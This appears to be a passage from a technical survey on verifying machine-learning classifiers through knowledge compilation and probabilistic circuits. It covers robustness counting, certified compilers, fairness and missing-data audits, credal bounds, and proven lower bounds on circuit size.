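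An auditor may also want the average robustness over all possible inputs. Computing this is at least as hard as deciding whether most assignments satisfy a formula. The researchers' algorithm counts the inputs that the classifier accepts, then those it would still accept after any single flip, then after any two, and so on. The sum of these counts is the total robustness of all accepted inputs. The neuron accepts four inputs, and only one of them stays accepted after any single flip, so the total is 5. The rejected inputs also total 5, so the average over all eight inputs is 10/8, or 1.25. For a large network, each stage joins many SDDs, so the calculation can take exponential time even if the original SDD is small.

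The two networks that distinguish 1 from 2 have the same architecture and training data, and differ only in the random seed used in training. Their accuracies are 1.25 percentage points apart, but their robustness differs much more.

| Robustness, in pixels | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Highest for any image | 27 | 13 |
| Average over the test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

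Nearly all of the 2^256 possible images look like random noise, so the averages in the first row mostly reflect the networks' behavior on noise. On real digits the gap is smaller but still large, and for some test images, flipping a single pixel changes the second network's output.

The figures for the test images do not require compilation, because a SAT solver can find the robustness of one decision at a time. Shi and colleagues note that such solver-based methods scale better. Compilation is more useful for questions that require counting over all inputs, such as the one in the first row of the table.

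### Bayesian network classifiers

A Bayesian network can also classify inputs by choosing the most probable value of one variable given the observed values of the others. If its treewidth is small, each decision is quick to compute, but an auditor who asks about all possible inputs still faces exponentially many. In *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Zhang and Darwiche (2026) compile such a network into one logical formula per class, each true for exactly the inputs the network assigns to that class.

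Their algorithm saves work by classifying many inputs at once. Suppose the hospital records the test result and whether the nurse called a doctor, but not whether the patient had a fever, and the network has to classify each patient as infected or uninfected. For a negative test, the program compares the two classes separately for each fever state. From the joint table, the probabilities with a fever are 0.008 for infected and 0.162 for uninfected. Without a fever, they are 0.002 and 0.648. "Uninfected" is more probable in both cases. The call depends only on the fever, so knowing whether the nurse called can change the probability of a fever but cannot reverse the classification. The program therefore classifies every patient with a negative test as uninfected without considering the call.

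If the test is positive, the network would classify a patient with a fever as infected and a patient without one as not infected, so the program also has to consider whether the nurse called a doctor. It finds that the network classifies patients with a positive test as infected exactly when the nurse called. The compiled formula for "infected" is "positive test and a call". In larger networks, the program uses a tree decomposition to find small groups of hidden variables that have the same role as fever in this example.

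Zhang and Darwiche compared the new algorithm with the best earlier one on 554 problems from five networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. The new algorithm solved 492 problems and the earlier one solved 166. On four problems with 22 yes/no features, the earlier algorithm took between three and eight hours, while the new one took between 12 seconds and 32 minutes. The circuits were also compact. The circuit for one class, which contained 1.7 million of the 4.2 million possible inputs, had only 2,453 nodes.

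The earlier algorithm handles only two classes, so every problem in the comparison had two. Zhang and Darwiche illustrate the multi-class version on a small network that diagnoses one of three types of a disease and has 18 possible inputs. The network diagnoses type 2 for a patient with high blood pressure, a normal heart rate and a positive CT scan. With more than two classes, an auditor can ask why the diagnosis was not type 0 in particular. One answer is that it would have been type 0 if the scan had been negative and the heart rate low.

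### Where compilation fails

No known compilation method stays efficient for all classifiers. The running time of Zhang and Darwiche's algorithm can grow exponentially with the number of features, and their test problems used at most 30, although two of the networks had 60 and 117 available. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) reports that earlier methods for neural networks handle only small ones and that constructing SDDs is extremely slow.

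The size of a compiled circuit is also hard to predict. The two networks that distinguish 1 from 2 have the same number of neurons, but one's SDD has eight times as many edges as the other's. A designer may therefore find out only after training whether the circuit fits in memory.

These methods also need discrete inputs. Before compiling a classifier that uses body temperature, a hospital would have to divide temperature into a few ranges and lose any differences within each range. The neural method requires step activations, but most neural networks pass continuous values between neurons. A network with 59 neurons and black-and-white inputs is tiny by current standards, so compilation is realistic for a small component that makes a final decision but not for a large model.

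### Checking the compiler

An exact answer from a compiled circuit is of little use if the circuit differs from the original classifier. Compilers are complicated, and a bug could make one leave out some inputs. Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*, guard against this by attaching a proof to the circuit. An existing compiler, D4, turns a logical formula into a circuit. Another program writes a proof that the circuit and the formula are equivalent, and a small checker verifies the proof. If either of the first two programs makes a mistake, the checker rejects the result, so only the checker has to be trustworthy.

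The three-input neuron shows what the proof has to establish. As a formula, the neuron is

(A or B) and (A or not-C) and (B or not-C).

A compiler could produce a circuit with two branches. The first requires C to be 0 and at least one of A and B to be 1. The second requires all three to be 1. The checker confirms that the branches can never be true together and that no "and" joins parts that share a variable, since counting relies on both properties.

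It then checks that every input the circuit accepts satisfies the formula. To test the bracket "A or not-C", it assumes that the bracket is false, so A is 0 and C is 1. The first branch fails because C is 1 and the second because A is 0, so the circuit never accepts an input that violates this bracket. It checks the other two brackets the same way.

The proof must also show that the circuit accepts every input that satisfies the formula. If C is 1, the second and third brackets require A and B to be 1, so the second branch accepts the input. If C is 0, the first bracket requires A or B to be 1, so the first branch accepts it. Without this half of the proof, an error in which the compiler dropped the second branch could go undetected. The circuit would then accept three inputs instead of four, and an auditor who asked whether the neuron ever outputs 1 when C is 1 would get the wrong answer.

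Bryant and colleagues also proved the checker correct in Lean, a language for writing programs and proving theorems about them. While doing so, they found and corrected a weakness in their proof rules. They also showed that an earlier certification method for D4 could accept a wrong circuit, because it allowed extra conditions that ruled out some of a formula's solutions as long as at least one remained.

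They tested the method on 180 formulas from a 2022 competition for programs that count solutions. D4 compiled 123 of them within its time limit, and the full proof succeeded for 111. For seven more, they could prove only that every input the circuit accepts satisfies the formula, which makes the circuit's count a lower bound. The remaining five were too large for any check. Writing and checking the proof typically took 12.5 times as long as the compilation, and some proof files exceeded 150 gigabytes. In thousands of runs, they never saw D4 produce a wrong result.

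Those tests used a faster checker written in C, which nobody had proved correct. Fichte and Szeider (2026), in *count-catcher*, later found that it reported wrong counts for 7 of 91 proofs. In one case, only the first 13 digits of a 19-digit count were right. The fault was in the arithmetic that produces the count, and changing one line fixed it. The Lean checker gave the right count every time, but it relied on two unproved statements, which Fichte and Szeider then proved. Their own tool turns a count into a Lean theorem about the formula. It did this for 96 of the 180 competition formulas, and its checks took about a quarter as long as the earlier Lean checker's.

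Both Lean tools still depend on Lean's compiler and on fast arithmetic routines without a correctness proof. The proof-writing program is also limited to circuits in which every "or" branches on a single variable, as D4's do, whereas SDDs can branch on conditions about several variables. The SDDs in the digit study therefore have no such proof, though Bryant and colleagues expect that extending the program to SDDs would take only modest effort. *Certifying Projected Knowledge Compilation* (Bryant, Tan and Heule, 2025) already extends the method to compilers that remove chosen variables from a formula. These could include the variables that represent hidden neurons.

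A larger gap for audits is that the proof starts from the formula, not from the trained classifier. If a program mistranslates the neurons into a formula, the checker will still accept a circuit that matches the faulty formula. Fichte and Szeider close a similar gap in mathematics by asking the user to prove that the formula's solutions correspond one to one with the objects to be counted. They used this method to prove that there are exactly 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 ways to fill an 8 by 8 grid so that each of eight symbols appears once in every row and column. For a neural network, the user would have to prove that the formula is true for exactly the inputs that the network accepts when it runs with the deployed program's weights and rounding.

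## Checking fairness, error rates and missing data over a population

A count of the inputs that a classifier accepts doesn't reflect how common each input is. A hospital wants to know how many of its actual patients the classifier will admit, and how many of those have no infection. Calculating these numbers requires a model of the patients as well as a model of the decision.

### When temperature readings are missing

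Suppose nurses fail to take the temperature of a fifth of patients, and these patients are a random selection. The component still admits a patient with a positive test if there is a fever or no temperature reading, and refuses everyone else. The shares of all patients who are admitted with and without an infection are

infected: 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.0756

not infected: 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.0324.

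In each line, the first two factors are the probabilities of the infection status and of a positive test. The bracket adds the probability of having no reading, 0.2, to the probability of having a reading that shows a fever. The component therefore admits 0.0756 + 0.0324 = 10.8% of patients, and 0.0324 / 0.108 = 30% of those admitted are not infected.

| | All temperatures taken | A fifth missing |
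|---|---|---|
| Patients admitted | 9% | 10.8% |
| Admitted patients who are not infected | 20% | 30% |
| Infected patients refused | 28% | 24.4% |

Half of the patients admitted without a temperature reading have no infection, but the component catches a few infections that it would otherwise miss.

A circuit gives these figures exactly because it performs the same sums. The program extends the patient circuit with an input node that indicates whether a reading exists, then multiplies the result by a circuit for the admission rule, as with the earlier rule "fever or positive test". In a larger system, the rule may be the harder part, because its circuit has to give the right decision for every pattern of missing readings, and 40 readings have about 1.1 trillion such patterns.

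### Fairness of decision programs

Many definitions of fairness compare such rates between groups. Saad, Rinard and Mansinghka (2020), in *SPPL*, present a programming language for calculating them. The user writes one program that generates random job applicants and another that decides whom to hire. SPPL translates both into a single sum-product expression, which is a probabilistic circuit extended to cover continuous and transformed variables. The decision program counts as fair if

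P(hired given minority and qualified) / P(hired given not minority and qualified) > 1 − ε,

where ε is the tolerated gap.

An "if" statement becomes a sum node with one branch for each outcome of the test. The translator calculates the probability of each outcome, uses it as the branch's weight, and conditions the branch on that outcome. To keep the result finite and valid, the language has several restrictions:

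- Loops must have a bounded number of steps.
- A program may define each variable only once, and both branches of an "if" must define the same variables. These rules make the expression decomposable and smooth.
- A new variable may be a function of only one existing random variable.
- The parameters of a distribution must be constants or take finitely many values.

The rule about functions of one variable excludes neural networks and support-vector machines, which add up many inputs. A user can get around the rule about parameters by dividing a continuous parameter into ranges, but the result is then approximate. Even a permitted program can produce an exponentially large expression, since the language can describe any discrete Bayesian network.

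Saad and colleagues tested SPPL on five decision trees with 4 to 44 conditions, each paired with three models of the applicants, for 15 tasks in all. SPPL took 0.01 to 0.12 seconds per task. FairSquare, an earlier verifier, took 1.4 to 264 seconds on 14 of the tasks and timed out on the other. VeriFair, which relies on sampling, took 0.9 to 152 seconds. At best, SPPL was 2,934 times faster than FairSquare and 3,500 times faster than VeriFair, and the verdicts agreed. But these tasks were only a third of FairSquare's benchmark set. The rest involve neural networks and support-vector machines, which the two older tools can handle because they approximate.

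### Fairness when people disclose only part of their record

A ratio between groups can look fair even when people with incomplete records are treated unequally. *Certifying Fairness of Probabilistic Circuits* (Selvam, Van den Broeck and Choi, 2022) searches for discrimination patterns, which are cases where disclosing a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, changes the probability of a favourable decision by more than a threshold δ. For example, suppose applicants who state only their occupation have a 60% chance of a loan, and those who also state that they are women have a 45% chance. The discrimination score is 0.15, so this is a pattern if δ is 0.1.

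Computing one score takes only a few passes through a circuit, but there are exponentially many partial records to check. The search starts with an empty record and adds one feature at a time. At each step it calculates an upper bound on the scores of all records that extend the current one, and skips them if the bound is below δ. The bound comes from the highest and lowest probabilities of a favourable decision that adding more features could produce. Complete records are enough to find these extremes, because the probability for a partial record is an average over its possible completions.

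If the circuit is deterministic, follows a vtree and has the decision at its root, finding the extremes takes time at most quadratic in the circuit's size. The root then splits the circuit into one for people who get a favourable decision and one for people who don't. The ratio of the two is also a circuit, which the program can maximise in linear time. If the search finishes without finding a pattern, this proves that the model has none.

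Selvam and colleagues learned circuits from COMPAS, a data set used to predict whether offenders will reoffend. In the circuit learned from the original data, the rates of favourable decisions differed between groups by 0.183, and 3,866 patterns scored above 0.05. Altering the data to remove bias cut the gap to 0.022, which many auditors would accept, but 578 patterns still scored above 0.05. A slightly weaker alteration gave a smaller gap of 0.019, but one pattern scored 0.225.

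A list of hundreds of patterns is hard to use, so they also look for patterns whose extensions are all discriminatory too. In another COMPAS model, one such pattern, for unmarried people with a low-to-medium supervision level, represented 512 of the 1,164 patterns above 0.1.

The certificate takes a lot of computation even for small models. On COMPAS, which has only seven features, finding the worst pattern took 24 seconds, compared with 40 seconds for checking every partial record. On a census data set with 13 features, exact search reached a highest score of 0.673 in ten minutes, while a sampling method reached 0.687 in the same time. Sampling is therefore better for finding examples of unfairness quickly, but it can never show that none exist.

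### Predictions when features are missing

Unlike the hospital's component, most predictors cannot sum out a missing temperature, because they only map complete inputs to outputs. Suppose a predictor estimates that patients with a positive test will stay six days if they have a fever and two days if not. Half of these patients have a fever, so the expected prediction for one whose temperature is missing is four days. A common shortcut, filling in the most frequent value among all patients, would assume no fever and give two days.

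*On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions* (Khosravi, Choi and colleagues, 2019) shows how to calculate such averages exactly by pairing a circuit for the features with a circuit for the predictor. The method breaks the average down into averages over matching pairs of nodes. Like multiplying two circuits, this requires them to share a vtree and takes time at most proportional to the product of their sizes. The predictor's circuit must also be deterministic. The same method gives the variance of the predictions.

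The result covers predictors of a quantity, such as length of stay. Many classifiers instead turn their score into a probability with an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. Computing the exact average of these probabilities is NP-hard, even with a shared vtree. Khosravi and colleagues approximate this average from the average score and, if needed, the score's variance and higher moments. On four regression data sets and two sets of images, their method generally predicted better than filling in means, medians or the most probable values.

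They also used it to examine a model of yearly health insurance costs. The expected prediction was $31,355 for smokers and $8,741 for non-smokers, and it was $974 higher for women than for men. For female smokers with one child, it was $30,974 in the southeast and $27,250 in the southwest, but the data included only four such people in the southeast and three in the southwest. Both regional figures are exact for the two circuits, but they are weak evidence about the actual groups because they rest mainly on patterns the feature circuit learned from other people's data.

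### Neural networks and continuous inputs

An auditor who needs to check a neural network can use a broader framework, but it doesn't guarantee polynomial time. In *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024) check whether a system meets a requirement with at least a chosen probability, given a model of its inputs. Weighted model integration divides the possible inputs into regions where the same conditions hold, integrates the probability density over each region that meets the requirement, and adds the results.

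For example, suppose patients' temperatures are evenly spread between 36 and 40 degrees, regardless of their test results. A rule admits patients above 38 degrees if the test is positive and above 39.5 if it is negative. Admitted patients fall into two regions, whose probabilities add up to 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.125, or about 19%.

Decision trees, random forests and many neural networks fit this scheme. In a network of ReLU units, each unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so the network is linear within each region. The framework can also check whether two models usually agree, or whether raising an input ever lowers the prediction.

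Morettin and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether people earn more than $35,000, without giving it their sex. In the invented training data, women had lower hourly wages. As the network's accuracy rose to 90%, the ratio of women's to men's positive prediction rates fell sharply. A network trained on unbiased data was just as accurate, but in about 20% of the input space it violated the requirement that increasing one of the inputs should not lower predicted income.

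Two problems keep the framework from running in polynomial time. First, the number of regions can double with each unit, and listing them is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Second, with many continuous inputs, each region is a many-sided solid whose exact volume is hard to compute. Morettin and colleagues reduce the number of regions by fixing any unit that cannot switch on or off within the inputs being checked. For a network with 96 hidden units and three inputs, this cut the average time to check the neighbourhood of one input from 276 seconds to 71. In larger neighbourhoods, inputs that failed the check still took 46 minutes each on average, even with the best ordering of the cases.

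### When the model of the population is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is Choi's point that a guarantee holds only for the modelled population. Comparing average loan decisions for men and women, for example, requires knowing how the features behind the decisions are distributed in each group. In the SPPL benchmarks, the fairness verdict could change with the population model, even though each verdict was correct for its own model. The tree with 44 conditions and one of the trees with 16 passed the fairness test when the applicants' features were independent and failed it under both models in which they were not.

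The model also has to describe how data go missing. Suppose nurses still don't take the temperature of a fifth of patients, but these are all patients without a fever. The component would then admit 11.4% of patients, and 33% of those admitted would have no infection.

Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, in *Towards a Unified Framework for Probabilistic Verification of AI Systems*, make the verifier, for example a regulator, responsible for modelling the environment, and assume that the model is accurate. This at least stops a developer from choosing a convenient population. But *Probabilistic Circuits for Uncertainty Quantification*, from ICLR Blogposts, points out that a circuit can fit the records well overall and still give poor conditional probabilities, because training rewards the fit of the joint distribution.

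The records may be biased. If past loan officers discriminated, an audit that treats their decisions as correct will count agreement with them as accuracy. *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions* (2020) instead treats the fair decision as a hidden variable behind the recorded decision. The audit's results then depend on assumptions about how the bias arose.

An auditor who is unsure of the population can calculate bounds over a set of plausible distributions, called a credal set. Suppose the hospital knows only that between 2% and 20% of its patients are infected. With a fifth of temperatures missing at random, the component admits between 5% and 18% of patients, and between 16% and 70% of those admitted are uninfected. These bounds are much less reassuring than the single figure of 30%, but they hold for any infection rate from 2% to 20% if the other probabilities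 are right.

Circuits can calculate some bounds of this kind directly. *Learning Credal Sum-Product Networks* (2019) describes circuits in which the weights at each sum node may vary within a set. To find the highest possible probability of an event, the program works upwards through the circuit, choosing the weights that maximise each sum. By contrast, exact bounds can be hard to compute in Bayesian networks with uncertain probabilities, even when treewidth is small, according to *CREPO* (2021).

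Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits*, avoid this by accepting an upper bound that may be too high. They compile the network into a circuit and maximise each sum node separately, which takes time linear in the circuit's size. The bound can be too high because the same uncertain probability can appear at several sum nodes, and the method lets it take a different value at each.

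In their medical example, at most 10% of patients have a severe strain of a disease. Half of those patients test positive, and between 40% and 80% have symptoms. The rule treats patients whose test result matches their symptoms, meaning both are positive or both are negative. The probability that a patient has the severe strain and goes untreated is at most 0.05, whatever the rate of symptoms. The relaxed calculation assumes a 40% rate of symptoms for patients who test positive and an 80% rate for those who test negative, and returns

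0.1 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.07.

A hospital that can tolerate a risk of 0.07 can rely on this answer, but one that needs a risk below 0.06 would reject a safe rule. Wijk and colleagues found that the bound was often nearly exact in tests on benchmark networks.

A designer can also make the population model itself less fragile. *PeTeR* (Ciotinga, Dai and Choi, 2026) adjusts a trained circuit so that it fits well even under the worst distribution within a set distance of the original. In a DNA data set, five changes to each record, chosen to do the most damage, lowered the original circuit's average log-likelihood (a measure of fit, where higher is better) from −80 to −118. The adjusted circuit scored −96 on the altered records and −84 on the unaltered ones. The adjustment does not bound the answer to an audit query, so an auditor would still need a credal set for that.

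After deployment, the hospital can compare the model with the patients who arrive. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) proposes a monitor that gives more weight to the parts of a model on which a verified property depends. In its loan example, the model gives members of one group a 70% chance of a loan and members of another a 40% chance, a fairness gap of 0.3. The monitor mainly checks whether those two rates match the decisions people receive, since errors elsewhere in the model would not change the gap.

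## Distributions that no small tractable model can represent

All the methods above start from a circuit small enough to query. A circuit of unlimited size can represent any distribution over yes/no variables by giving every possible record its own branch, but with 40 variables that takes about 1.1 trillion branches. Most useful distributions have some regularity that allows a much smaller circuit. For certain distributions, however, researchers have proved that every circuit with the required structure is exponentially large.

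### Exact representation

A distribution with intractable marginals cannot have a small, smooth, decomposable circuit, since such a circuit would make the marginals easy to compute. In *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks*, Martens and Medabalimi (2014) consider the argument that this limitation matters little, because such distributions may be impossible to learn in practice and any other model that represents them compactly must also lack fast inference. They therefore ask whether small circuits of this kind also fail to represent some distributions that do allow fast inference.

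There is a distribution that no smooth, decomposable circuit of polynomial size can represent, however many layers the circuit has. Small circuits cannot approximate it arbitrarily closely either. Yet a program can compute its marginals in time roughly proportional to n^1.19 for n variables, and several other kinds of deep generative model can represent it compactly. The proof of these limits does not rely on P ≠ NP or any other unproven assumption.

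Martens and Medabalimi also show that each extra layer lets small circuits represent more distributions, though the benefit falls off sharply once the number of layers reaches about the square of log n. They show too that circuits in which no node feeds into more than one other are weaker than circuits that reuse nodes. LearnSPN, the learning method described earlier, produces the weaker kind.

de Colnet and Mengel (2021), in *A Compilation of Succinctness Results for Arithmetic Circuits*, prove exponential gaps between several classes of circuit, again without unproven assumptions. One of their functions is simple enough to follow in full. Suppose a hospital has n wards, some pairs of wards share staff, and each ward either has an outbreak (1) or does not (0). Draw a link between any two wards that share staff, and give each combination of outbreaks a weight that doubles for every link with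 an outbreak at either end:

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = product over all links (i, j) of (1 + max(xᵢ, xⱼ)).

Dividing by the total weight turns this into a probability distribution. The weight of a single combination is easy to calculate, but the calculation is not decomposable, because each ward appears in the factors for all its links. De Colnet and Mengel prove that if the graph is an expander, every smooth circuit that computes F and follows a vtree has size exponential in n.

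The proof starts by writing F as a sum of at most s terms, where s is the number of nodes in the circuit. Each term multiplies a function of one group of wards by a function of the remaining wards. Because the circuit follows a vtree, all the terms use the same two groups, and each group contains at least a third of the wards.

The values of F form a table with a row for each combination of outbreaks in the first group and a column for each combination in the second. The rank of a table is the largest number of its rows such that none is a weighted sum of the others. A single term's table has rank 1 because its rows are all multiples of one another. Adding s tables of rank 1 gives a table of rank at most s, so the circuit needs at least as many nodes as the rank of F's table.

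If two separate links run between the groups and all other wards are free of outbreaks, the table is as follows.

| First group | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

None of the four rows is a weighted sum of the others, so the rank is 4. Each additional separate link doubles the rank. In an expander, the number of separate links between the two groups grows in proportion to n, however the vtree divides the wards. With 40 such links, the circuit needs at least 1.1 trillion nodes. Expanders also have large treewidth, and a circuit with a vtree cannot stay small despite it, as it could with the 40 copies of one test result.

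### The price of determinism

A related argument concerns how much larger a circuit may need to be if it must be deterministic, a property that makes MAP queries tractable. For a logical circuit, the table contains only zeros and ones, and the simple pieces are rectangles, each a set of rows and a set of columns such that the function is 1 wherever they cross. Simone Bova and colleagues published the argument in 2016, and *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits* (Leland and Choi, 2025) summarises it.

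A small decomposable circuit gives a small set of rectangles that together cover every input it accepts. To find them, we choose a node that covers between a third and two thirds of the variables. The inputs that the circuit accepts by way of this node form a rectangle. We remove those inputs and repeat with another node until the circuit accepts nothing, which takes at most as many steps as the circuit has nodes. If the circuit is also deterministic, the rectangles do not overlap, and some functions need far more rectangles when overlaps are forbidden.

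One example is Martin Sauerhoff's function, which takes an n × n grid of 0s and 1s. A row or column is "good" if its number of 1s is divisible by 3, and the function is true if the number of good rows or the number of good columns is odd. An OBDD that reads the grid row by row can check the rows with six states, tracking only the current row's remainder and whether the number of good rows so far is odd. A second OBDD can check the columns the same way, reading column by column. Joining the two with "or" gives a decomposable circuit whose size grows only as n², the number of entries.

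Some grids meet both conditions, so this circuit is not deterministic. A deterministic circuit would have to separate those grids from the rest, and Bova and colleagues proved that the size of any such circuit must be exponential in n.

de Colnet and Mengel carry such results over to probabilistic circuits with nonnegative weights. Replacing every positive weight with 1, addition with "or" and multiplication with "and" produces a logical circuit of the same size and structure. It accepts exactly the assignments that have positive probability. A small deterministic probabilistic circuit that gave positive probability only to the grids Sauerhoff's function accepts would thus yield a small deterministic logical circuit for the function, which does not exist.

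### Allowing some error

Designers fit circuits to data, so they rarely need to represent a distribution exactly. *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models*, a fuller version of the work by Leland and Choi, examines whether allowing a small error would remove these barriers. It measures error mainly by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome.

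Their first result uses a logical formula f over variables X₁ to Xₙ and an extra variable Y, which acts as a switch. They define a new formula:

f' = (Y and f) or (not-Y and X₁ and X₂ and … and Xₙ).

When Y is true, f' has the same solutions as f. When Y is false, it has one solution, with every X true. If f has M solutions, f' therefore has M + 1. Let P be the distribution that makes all of these equally likely. Then

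P(Y=1) = M / (M + 1).

This probability is 0 if f has no solution and at least one half otherwise. For the formula in the first section, which holds for 11 of 16 assignments, it would be 11/12.

Suppose a program could quickly turn any f' into a model Q that has tractable marginals and a total variation distance from P of less than 1/4. Q(Y=1) would then be below 1/4 if f had no solution and above 1/4 if it had one. A single marginal query would show whether f has a solution, so the program would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Leland and Choi conclude that constructing such an approximation is NP-hard. Training usually minimises Kullback-Leibler divergence instead of total variation distance, but a divergence below 1/8 guarantees a distance below 1/4, so constructing a model with a divergence that low is also NP-hard.

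This covers every kind of model with tractable marginals, including kinds not yet invented. But it shows only that the model is hard to find, and a small one may still exist. When f has no solution, for example, P puts all its probability on one assignment, and a circuit with a single product represents it exactly, but it is hard to know that this is the right circuit. Leland and Choi also state that small tractable models cannot approximate every distribution unless P = NP, but the reduction alone does not support that stronger claim.

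Their second result does rule out small circuits, without any unproven assumption. They turn the small decomposable circuit for Sauerhoff's function into a probabilistic one. Any deterministic, decomposable circuit within a total variation distance of about 1/16 of the resulting distribution has size exponential in n. The proof removes from the deterministic circuit every path that leads only to very improbable grids. If the circuit was a close approximation, what remains accepts nearly the same grids as Sauerhoff's function, and Sauerhoff had shown that even a rough match takes exponentially many separate rectangles. A learning program that considers only small deterministic, decomposable circuits therefore cannot approximate this distribution that closely, however much data it has.

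Even a close approximation can give badly wrong answers to some audit queries. If the total variation distance between the approximation and the true distribution is below 0.001, every marginal is correct to within 0.001, and so is the probability of the most likely assignment. But a conditional probability can be off by much more when the condition is rare. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a certain combination of symptoms, and 90% of these patients are infected. An approximation that puts the figure at 10%, and is correct about everyone else, has a total variation distance of only 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008. If an auditor asks how likely these patients are to be infected, exact inference on the approximation will give an answer that is wrong by 80 percentage points.

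### Fast marginals without a small circuit

Martens and Medabalimi's example suggested that some model could keep the fast marginals of circuits and represent more distributions compactly. Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization*, investigate how far such a model could go. They begin with what the known tractable models have in common, which is that each can be written as a circuit that computes a multilinear polynomial, meaning one in which no variable is squared or raised to a higher power. For fever and test result in the hospital, the polynomial is

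p(F, T) = 0.65 − 0.48 F − 0.56 T + 0.48 F T.

Setting F and T to 0 or 1 in the polynomial gives the four joint probabilities. A program can compute any marginal with one evaluation by setting each variable it sums out to one half and doubling the result once for each. For example, with F = 1/2 and T = 1, the polynomial equals 0.09, and doubling it gives 0.18, the probability of a positive test.

Broadrick and colleagues then construct a function whose marginals are fast to compute. If #P problems have no fast solution, which is a standard assumption and weaker than P ≠ NP, no program can efficiently build a small circuit of this kind for the function. The function consists of parity constraints, like the check bit in the record of 40 fields described earlier. A single check bit has a small circuit, but this function has many overlapping constraints. The function's variables are x₁ to xₙ and,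 for every triple (i, j, k), two more variables y and z. For each triple, an odd number of xᵢ, xⱼ, xₖ and y must be 1, and exactly one of y and z must be 1.

Marginals are easy to compute because parity constraints are linear equations in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. After fixing any variables the auditor asks about, a program can solve the remaining equations by Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time. Each independent equation halves the number of solutions. If 40 variables and 15 consistent, independent equations remain, there are 2^25 solutions, or about 34 million.

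To show that a small circuit is unlikely, Broadrick and colleagues use a query that circuits answer quickly but Gaussian elimination does not. It asks for the total over all assignments with exactly k ones. In a circuit, a program can attach a symbol t to every variable that equals 1 and collect the powers of t. For fever and test result this gives

0.65 + 0.26 t + 0.09 t²,

so 26% of patients have exactly one of the two signs.

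For the parity function, the same query is #P-hard. Fixing y to 0 and z to 1 for a triple forces an odd number of its three x variables to be 1. Leaving y and z free removes the constraint, because y can take whichever value satisfies it. Each pair of y and z contributes exactly one 1, so a solution always has n³ ones plus the number among the x variables. Counting the solutions with n³ + k ones therefore gives the number of x assignments that have exactly k ones and satisfy any chosen set of three-variable parity constraints. That counting problem was already known to be #P-complete, and a program that could quickly build a small circuit for the function could solve it.

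Circuits are also the best possible model for an even stronger kind of query, in which the evidence is uncertain. Suppose a nurse feels a patient's forehead and gets an impression twice as likely with a fever as without one. A program can double the probability of every combination that includes a fever and then rescale. For a patient with a positive test and no temperature reading, this raises the probability of infection from 0.5 to 0.6. Answering such queries, with any weights on any variables, amounts to evaluating the polynomial at arbitrary points.

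Broadrick and colleagues prove that if a program answers all such queries in polynomial time, a small circuit can be built quickly. They follow one path through the program's comparisons and build the circuit from the arithmetic along it. The proof assumes an idealised computer that stores any real number exactly and does arithmetic on it in a single step. Whether the result holds for ordinary computers is an open question. A designer who needs only plain marginals might therefore do better with some future model than with circuits, but one who also needs to weigh uncertain evidence probably could not.

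### Negative weights and squared circuits

A sum node in an ordinary probabilistic circuit has nonnegative weights, so it can add probability but not subtract it. Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that a single subtraction can make an arithmetic circuit exponentially smaller. But according to Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *A Quantum Information Theoretic Approach to Tractable Probabilistic Models*, a circuit with negative weights may return a negative "probability" for some assignment, and checking that it never does is NP-hard. This also makes learning the weights practically infeasible unless the circuit's design rules out negative results.

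One such design squares the circuit's output. Suppose a circuit adds up 40 yes/no signs and subtracts 20. The result is negative for a patient with fewer than 20 signs, but squaring it makes it positive. The squares add up to 10 × 2^40 over all possible records, so dividing each square by that total gives a valid distribution, in which a patient never has exactly 20 signs. A program finds such a total by multiplying the circuit by itself, which is efficient if the circuit follows a vtree, though the product can be as large as the square of the original circuit's size.

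Zuidberg Dos Martires generalises this approach with positive unital circuits, which pass matrices from node to node instead of single numbers. The matrices are positive semidefinite, the matrix counterpart of nonnegative, and every operation in the circuit keeps them so. Ordinary probabilistic circuits are the special case in which all the matrices are diagonal, and squared circuits are another. Marginals remain tractable. One version needs only decomposability, whereas earlier models with subtraction had always required a vtree.

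Subtraction makes no difference in a deterministic circuit, as de Colnet and Mengel show. For any assignment, only one chain of choices through the sum nodes gives a non-zero product. That product is a probability, so it must contain an even number of negative weights, and making them all positive leaves it unchanged.

Their lower bound for the ward function also covers circuits with negative weights, because the rank argument doesn't depend on the signs of the numbers. It extends to squared circuits too, because multiplying out a squared circuit of size s that computed the ward function would give a circuit of size about s² with the same vtree, which must be exponentially large by the lower bound. Leland and Choi's reduction also applies to squared and positive unital circuits, since both have tractable marginals.

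Much less is known about decomposable circuits that allow subtraction but have no vtree and are not deterministic. De Colnet and Mengel report that the best proven lower bound for this class is only nearly quadratic, and that improving it is a well-known open problem. Such circuits might be far more compact than ordinary ones on many distributions, but we cannot determine this with current methods.

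### Consequences for a component with one task

Lower bounds describe how a model's size must grow as the problem gets larger, so they are of little use for judging a small component. With 16 yes/no inputs, even the full joint table has only 65,536 rows. The bounds also don't specify the exact rate of growth. If a circuit's size had to grow as 2^(n/10), the growth would be exponential, but a circuit with 100 inputs would need only about 1,000 nodes.

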